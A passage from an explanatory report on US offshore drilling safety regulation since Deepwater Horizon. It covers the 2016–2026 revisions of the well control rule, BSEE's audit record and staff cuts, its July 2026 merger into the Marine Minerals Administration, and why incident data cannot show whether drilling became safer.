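BSEE received about 118,000 comments on its proposal, more than 117,000 of which followed a form letter. A large majority raised significant concerns about the changes. Opponents included state attorneys general, members of Congress and environmental groups. Many argued that BSEE had no new evidence to justify rewriting a rule that was only two years old. WorkBoat's *BSEE issues revised well control rule* reports critics' objections that the revision removed too many technical reviews, including outside certification of emergency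 equipment. The point about certification is partly right, since BSEE no longer approved the certifiers in advance, but the revised rule still required independent certification.

Exceptions to the 2016 rule were already common before BSEE revised it. *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, a timeline kept by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, cites reporting that BSEE had granted 1,700 waivers from the rule before it published the revision. That many waivers made the rule less strict in practice than its text implied. However, the regulations let operators propose alternative methods, and the total does not separate equally safe substitutes from missing safeguards.

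Environmental groups sued in June 2019. According to Harvard EELP, they alleged that BSEE had disregarded the evidence behind the 2016 rule without a reasoned explanation and had failed to consider the harm to offshore safety. They also said BSEE had adopted the API bulletin on lost mud without giving the public a proper chance to comment. The bulletin was easy to challenge because, as BSEE acknowledged, API may not have developed it through its usual consensus process.

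The case moved to a federal court in Louisiana and was still pending when Interior revised the rule again in August 2023. Miyoko Sakashita of the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs, told Insurance Journal (2023) that the new version would probably resolve the case. How the case formally ended is unclear, but the 2019 rule remained in force until Interior changed it.

### Tightening in 2023, loosening in 2026

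President Joe Biden ordered a review of the 2019 rule on his first day in office, in January 2021. The review mostly supported the rule, and BSEE (2022) proposed changes that focused on what BOPs must be able to do and left most of the Trump-era text alone. The final version took effect in October 2023.

The most important change was to when the BOP must be able to seal the well. The 2016 rule required this "at all times", while the 2019 version required it only in the event of a kick. According to the Interior Department's summary, the 2023 revision requires BOPs to be able to close and seal at any time against the highest pressure expected at the surface, with some specified exceptions. It also requires underwater vehicles to be able to both open and close key parts of the BOP, whereas the 2019 version required only closing. The 2023 revision kept the option of testing every 21 days.

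In January 2025, Trump ordered another review. The resulting proposal, published on February 23 (Federal Register, 2026), is narrow. Operators would have 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a BOP failure. BSEE said that the shorter deadline might force them to bring a BOP up from the sea floor prematurely. Operators would also no longer have to send the same failure report to BSEE and its designated data collector, and they would keep the qualifications of their outside engineers on file instead of submitting them. BSEE estimated that the changes would save the industry a total of $43,441 a year.

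The comment period closed on March 25, 2026. There is no sign that Interior has since issued a final rule, so the 2023 requirements appear to remain in force.

| Requirement | 2016 rule | 2019 rule | 2023 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of failure investigation | No separate deadline | Within 120 days of failure | Within 90 days of failure | Within 120 days of failure |
| Latest date for finishing it | 120 days after failure | 240 days after failure | 210 days after failure | 240 days after failure |
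| Who receives failure reports, besides the manufacturer | BSEE | BSEE or its designated collector | Both | The collector, if BSEE has named one |
| When the BOP must be able to seal the well | At all times | During a kick | Always, with specified exceptions | No change |
| Routine pressure tests | Every 14 days | Every 14 days, or 21 with approval | Every 14 days, or 21 with approval | No change |
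| Outside engineers | BSEE approves them in advance | Operator chooses a qualified engineer or firm | Operator chooses and sends BSEE their qualifications | Operator keeps the qualifications on file |

Comparing each revision only with the one before can be misleading, as the deadline for investigating failures shows. The 2016 rule required operators to complete the investigation within 120 days. The 2019 version gave them 120 days to begin and another 120 to finish. In 2023, Interior cut the first period to 90 days, which still left operators 90 days more than the original rule had allowed. The 2026 proposal would restore the 2019 limits.

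The June 2026 update of industry standards included standards for well workovers and equipment integrity. In August, the Interior Department proposed easing its separate rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, including those on real-time monitoring of blowout preventers.

### How much of the 2016 rule remains

Most of the physical safeguards remain. Subsea BOPs still need two full sets of shear rams, automatic emergency closure and a way to center the pipe. Operators must have containment equipment available, and the default drilling margin is still 0.5 ppg. The lasting losses are mostly in supervision. BSEE does not approve the outside engineers in advance, nobody has to write the annual report on each subsea BOP, and onshore staff no longer have to monitor the well.

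Cost probably explains some of this pattern. By 2019 companies had been preparing for years to install the new equipment, whereas tests and outside reviews took time and money on every well. Each reversal was also slow because a new administration had to follow the procedure for changing regulations and could not simply cancel its predecessor's version. The first Trump review took about two years to produce a final rule, and the Biden review took more than two and a half.

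### What the failure reports show

Since late 2016, operators have reported BOP failures to SafeOCS, a confidential system run by the US Transportation Department's Bureau of Transportation Statistics. In its 2019 rule, BSEE used the 2017 results, which cover 1,129 failures, 1,044 of them on subsea BOPs. Operators found 946 of the failures (84 percent) while the BOP was not in operation. Wear and tear was the most common root cause, at 54 percent.

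These numbers are less alarming than they look, because the rule counts any condition that stops a component from meeting its specification as a failure, and crews ideally find such problems before the BOP goes into operation. The remaining 183 failures matter more. BSEE reported that monitoring caught at least as many of the failures during operation as additional testing did, and took this as support for letting operators with better monitoring test less often.

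That supports more monitoring, but it does not establish that testing every 21 days is as safe as testing every 14. BSEE treated the 2017 figures as a baseline for the 14-day schedule. To judge the change, it would need to compare them with later results from BOPs on the 21-day schedule. Even that comparison would not cover the hardest part of a BOP's job, cutting pipe in a flowing well, because routine pressure tests do not involve it. The rule relies on laboratory tests and engineers' calculations for that.

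## The regulator since 2011, its 2026 merger and the evidence on safety

BSEE enforced the SEMS and well control rules from October 2011 until July 2026, when the Interior Department merged it back into a bureau that also leases the seabed. Auditors repeatedly criticized BSEE's management in its early years. It had addressed most of those criticisms by 2021, but its workforce has since shrunk.

### BSEE's record

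The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the Interior Department's management of oil and gas on its list of high-risk programs in February 2011. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) reported that the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) still investigated accidents under policies from before the Macondo blowout. Those policies did not require investigators to plan their work, document evidence or check its quality. BSEE also had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine, and said this made its enforcement inconsistent.

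The next audit, GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017), put much of the blame on BSEE's leaders. In 2012 they began developing a system to direct inspectors to the riskiest production facilities. They halted a pilot of this system in 2016 because of doubts about the risk model and unclear instructions for inspectors. Regional staff had tried similar inspections before and could have spotted the problems, but headquarters made little use of their advice. BSEE also tried three times to develop measures of its performance, but by November 2016 it was using none of them.

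BSEE then issued new investigation handbooks and enforcement procedures, and started risk-based inspections in the Gulf in 2018. GAO eventually closed every recommendation in both reports as implemented. In 2021 GAO decided that BSEE had met all the criteria for the restructuring and took that part of Interior's oil and gas work off its high-risk list. The decision was about management and did not assess whether drilling had become safer. According to 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*, GAO credited a program of more than 180 reforms under BSEE's director, Scott Angelle.

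Congress had also given the bureau more staff. The average number of inspectors rose from 77 in 2010 to 147 in 2017, then fell to 126 in 2024, according to BSEE (2025). Inspectors made fewer visits overall in 2024 than in 2010, but companies had removed more than half of their platforms, so production visits per platform rose from 1.2 to 1.9.

BSEE did worse at preparing for spills. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*, dated November 2026, found that the rules for companies' spill response plans still dated from 1997. BSEE started work on new rules soon after it was created in 2011, but in May 2026 a proposal to add lessons from Deepwater Horizon was stalled within Interior. BSEE had also carried out fewer spill exercises and equipment checks each year since 2019. It met its target for the most valuable unannounced exercises only once in seven years. Officials cited fewer plans to oversee, different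 priorities and too few staff.

Pipelines are a similar case. MMS proposed new pipeline safety rules in 2007, but GAO found that the effort had stalled and that BSEE considered the existing rules outdated. Slow rulemaking protected the SEMS and well control rules from sudden repeal, but it has also kept weak rules in place.

BOEM and BSEE together had about 1,500 full-time staff under President Biden and about 1,000 in 2026, according to *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026). Many left through buyouts and early retirement. For fiscal year 2027, the Trump administration proposed 874 staff and 42 percent less funding than the year before, including a 37 percent cut to oil spill research. The article also reports a proposed 20 percent staff cut, but going from about 1,000 to 874 would be a cut of about 13 percent, so the figures probably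 start from different baselines.

Meanwhile, the regulator's workload is growing. A 2025 budget law requires more lease sales in the Gulf and off Alaska, and Interior wants to open the seabed to mining. In the fall of 2025, BSEE's top safety official in Alaska wrote in a public comment that cuts had left the office "below sustainable levels". The administration put the official on leave after the press reported the comment.

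### What the merger changes

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum announced the merger on April 3, 2026 and signed Secretary's Order 3451 on July 10. The order gives all the functions, staff and powers of BOEM and BSEE to the Marine Minerals Administration (MMA). The revenue office, ONRR, remains separate and keeps its own chain of command. All existing regulations remain in force.

The MMA's director reports to the same Assistant Secretary as the directors of BOEM and BSEE did. But a dispute between leasing and safety no longer has to go to the Assistant Secretary, because one director can settle it inside the bureau, and people outside may never hear of it.

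The order sets two deadlines:

- By April 10, 2027, the director must settle the MMA's structure, including where inspectors and leasing staff will work and who has authority over safety and environmental enforcement.
- By July 10, 2027, the director must report to the Secretary on steps to expand and modernize the safety and inspection program. That will be difficult if Congress accepts the proposed cuts.

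Burgum's order lets the director decide whether to create a separate safety division with its own head, though Burgum could have required one. The directors and staff of the old bureaus keep the authority they need to run their operations until the MMA takes over each function.

Within a week, the new bureau had released a proposed leasing notice for offshore critical minerals, according to *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale* (Schuler, 2026). The Interior Department promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks" in *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, and the merger itself changed no rules. But Interior was already revising the well control rule, and in August it proposed to loosen the Arctic drilling rules.

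By then the MMA's acting director, Matt Giacona, was due to leave at the start of September for Halliburton, the company that had supplied the cement at Macondo (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Interior does not appear to have settled the bureau's final structure since.

### Did separation matter?

Interior justifies the merger by arguing that the two bureaus duplicated leadership, computer systems and support staff, although their regional offices already shared locations in New Orleans, Camarillo and Anchorage. The order contains no estimate of the savings. Interior also argues that the Macondo disaster came mainly from companies' operational failures, not from the way MMS was organized.

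The investigations support the point about the companies, but the National Commission also blamed MMS's combined duties for "internal tensions and a confusion of goals". In the order, the Interior Department describes the original conflict of interest mainly as one between regulating drilling and collecting revenue, which ONRR's independence still prevents. The Commission also worried about pressure to lease and produce more, which ONRR does not address.

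Critics expect this pressure to return. Taryn Kiekow Heimer, director of ocean energy at the environmental group NRDC, called the separation "a hard-won lesson" in NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers requested an investigation of the reorganization two days before Burgum signed the order. Juliette Kayyem, who helped lead the federal response to the 2010 spill, told Northey and Stevenson that when one agency has both jobs, the push for licensing "starts to overwhelm".

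Walter Cruickshank, a former acting director of BOEM who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, has given the most concrete account of what separation achieved. With BSEE as its own bureau, a safety official automatically attended the regular meetings between Interior's political leaders and its bureau heads. Before that, he said, offshore safety mostly came up after an accident. He thinks a merged bureau could give safety the same prominence if its leaders wanted to.

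There is little evidence that leasing corrupted safety work at MMS, and the National Academies found none that was compelling in 2023. In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), a book about regulators with competing duties, Christopher Carrigan studied MMS and also warned against blaming its failure simply on its combination of duties, because splitting up related work makes it harder to coordinate. The National Academies still counted BSEE's "clear and focused safety mission" among the improvements since 2010, and a new structure can help even if the old one did not cause the accident.

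BSEE's history also shows the limits of a separate bureau. In 2011, BSEE had its regional environmental staff report to a division chief at headquarters instead of to regional managers, so that environmental concerns would get enough weight. It reversed this safeguard in February 2015, although it had no leasing program to protect, and GAO found no explanation in BSEE's planning documents. BSEE's spill exercises also declined years before the merger.

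Losing a third of the staff is therefore probably more dangerous than the merger. Inspectors and engineers do the checking, and a merged bureau with enough of them could oversee drilling better than a separate one with too few. The merger does make it easier for leaders to move the remaining staff from safety to leasing, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

### Did drilling become safer?

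BSEE says on its SEMS page that injury and incident rates have generally fallen since 2010. That is true of injuries. Operators reported 1.25 recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked in 2010, and the rate was 0.47 in 2025, according to BSEE (2026). The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because before 2019 the reporting form was unclear and some operators counted their more serious cases twice.

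A better measure is the rate of cases that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer. It fell from 0.45 in 2010 to 0.27 in 2015, then stayed near 0.3 except in the pandemic years, when operators also reported COVID-19 cases. It dropped to 0.22 in 2025. No worker died in oil and gas operations on the OCS that year, according to the blog Bud's Offshore Energy.

Other incidents do not show the same improvement. A loss of well control is an uncontrolled flow of fluid from a well, either underground or at the surface. The table shows totals of BSEE's yearly counts divided by the amount of activity, because drilling hours and the number of platforms both fell by more than half between 2011 and 2024.

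| Average rate | 2011–2015 | 2016–2020 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of well control per million hours of drilling and well work | 0.083 | 0.045 | 0.161 |
| Oil spills of more than one barrel per 1,000 platforms and rigs, per year | 10.0 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Fires per 1,000 platforms and rigs, per year | 40 | 39 | 86 |

Most of the increase in recorded fires may come from better reporting. BSEE told companies in 2019 that soot, charring or a smell could be evidence of a reportable fire. Only 2 percent of the fires in 2024 were in the most serious class, according to BSEE's *Safety and Environmental Performance Trends for Industry Benchmarking* (2025).

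The increase in losses of well control is harder to explain away, but it is based on 14 events, all between 2021 and 2023. Five were underground flows, six reached the surface and three involved equipment failures. There were none in 2024 or, according to BSEE's *Offshore Incident Statistics*, in 2025. Including those two years lowers the rate since 2021 to about 0.13. BSEE's publications also give different counts for some years. For 2013, its performance table gives seven events, while its incident statistics, which then used fiscal years, give nine.

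A handful of events a year is too few to credit the 2016 well control rule for the good years or blame the 2019 revision for the bad ones. The rate had also already dropped in 2015, before the rule existed.

### Why the data cannot settle the question

None of these rates measures the risk of another Macondo. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) explains that injury rates mostly reflect falls, lifting accidents and similar hazards, and that experts do not consider them a guide to the risk of blowouts and explosions. The companies on the Deepwater Horizon had very good records of preventing ordinary injuries.

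Failures of safety equipment are closer to the causes of a disaster, but they are also hard to interpret. A well has several layers of protection, so the failure of one rarely leads to a major accident, and nobody has worked out how the number of such failures relates to the chance that all the layers fail together. Reports of blowout preventer failures fell from 995 in 2019 to 389 in 2021, much faster than drilling hours. Either the equipment improved or operators reported fewer of its failures. For valves that shut off production in an emergency, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics estimated that more than 41 percent of failures in 2020 went unreported.

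Near-miss reports might eventually give earlier warning. Companies responsible for most OCS production now share them voluntarily through SafeOCS, but the data cover only a short period and the committee could not calculate rates from them. The committee concluded that the data were too poor to estimate the industry's risk of a major accident, and that any assessment would have to rely on expert judgment.

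The absence of another disaster since 2010 is also weak evidence that the reforms made drilling safer. Suppose, for illustration, that the old system would produce one disaster every 30 years on average, and that disasters happen independently. Without any improvement, the chance of 16 years without a disaster would be e^(−16/30), or about 59 percent. If the reforms had halved the risk, the chance would be e^(−16/60), or about 77 percent.

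If someone initially thought "no improvement" and "half the risk" were equally likely, the years without a disaster should raise their estimate of the second to only about 57 percent. Even if the reforms had made disasters impossible, this quiet period would be only 1.7 times as likely as it would be with no reform. At the old rate, the chance of going without a disaster would fall below 5 percent only after about 90 years. By then the wells, equipment and companies would have changed too much for the comparison to mean much.

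In 2008, a long period without a major offshore disaster would also have seemed to prove that the old system worked. A series of disasters in the 1970s and 1980s had killed hundreds of people, including 167 on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988. The National Academies describe a gap of 20 years between those disasters and the Montara blowout off Australia in 2009, which was followed by Macondo in 2010.

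### The overall verdicts

Without usable accident data, reviewers have mostly judged the reforms by whether government and industry carried them out. In April 2012 Oil Spill Commission Action, a group formed by former members of the National Commission, gave the Obama administration a B for its response, industry a C+ and Congress a D.

A National Academies committee reached a similar conclusion in 2023. It thought the reforms had together reduced the industry's risk, although companies and regulators had not fully carried them out. It called the SEMS mandate potentially the most significant reform. The industry had also adopted or updated more than 250 safety standards and set up two organizations that keep equipment ready to cap a deepwater well, which can't prevent a blowout but could greatly shorten a spill like Macondo's.

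The industry's new safety institute, the Center for Offshore Safety, only partly follows the Commission's advice. It is part of API rather than fully independent, and its members account for about 60 percent of OCS production.

The committee also listed several major recommendations that the government had not adopted, or had adopted only in part:

- **Funding.** Congress has not made the industry pay the full cost of its regulators, although it did increase BSEE's budget.
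- **Whistleblowers.** Workers who report dangers have no stronger legal protection than in 2011. BSEE says that this would need an act of Congress.
- **Contractors.** They do at least 80 percent of the work offshore, but BSEE could not require them to have a SEMS. A federal court in Louisiana ruled in 2016 that it could not fine them either.
- **The safety case.** Interior chose SEMS instead. In 2016 BSEE did add a general duty to reduce risks to "the lowest level practicable", but it has not explained whether or how this applies to SEMS.
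- **Safety culture.** The committee found little visible evidence that companies were working together to improve it, and BSEE's inspections still concentrated on equipment.

The committee's list of improvements began with the creation of a bureau devoted only to safety, which the July 2026 order reversed.
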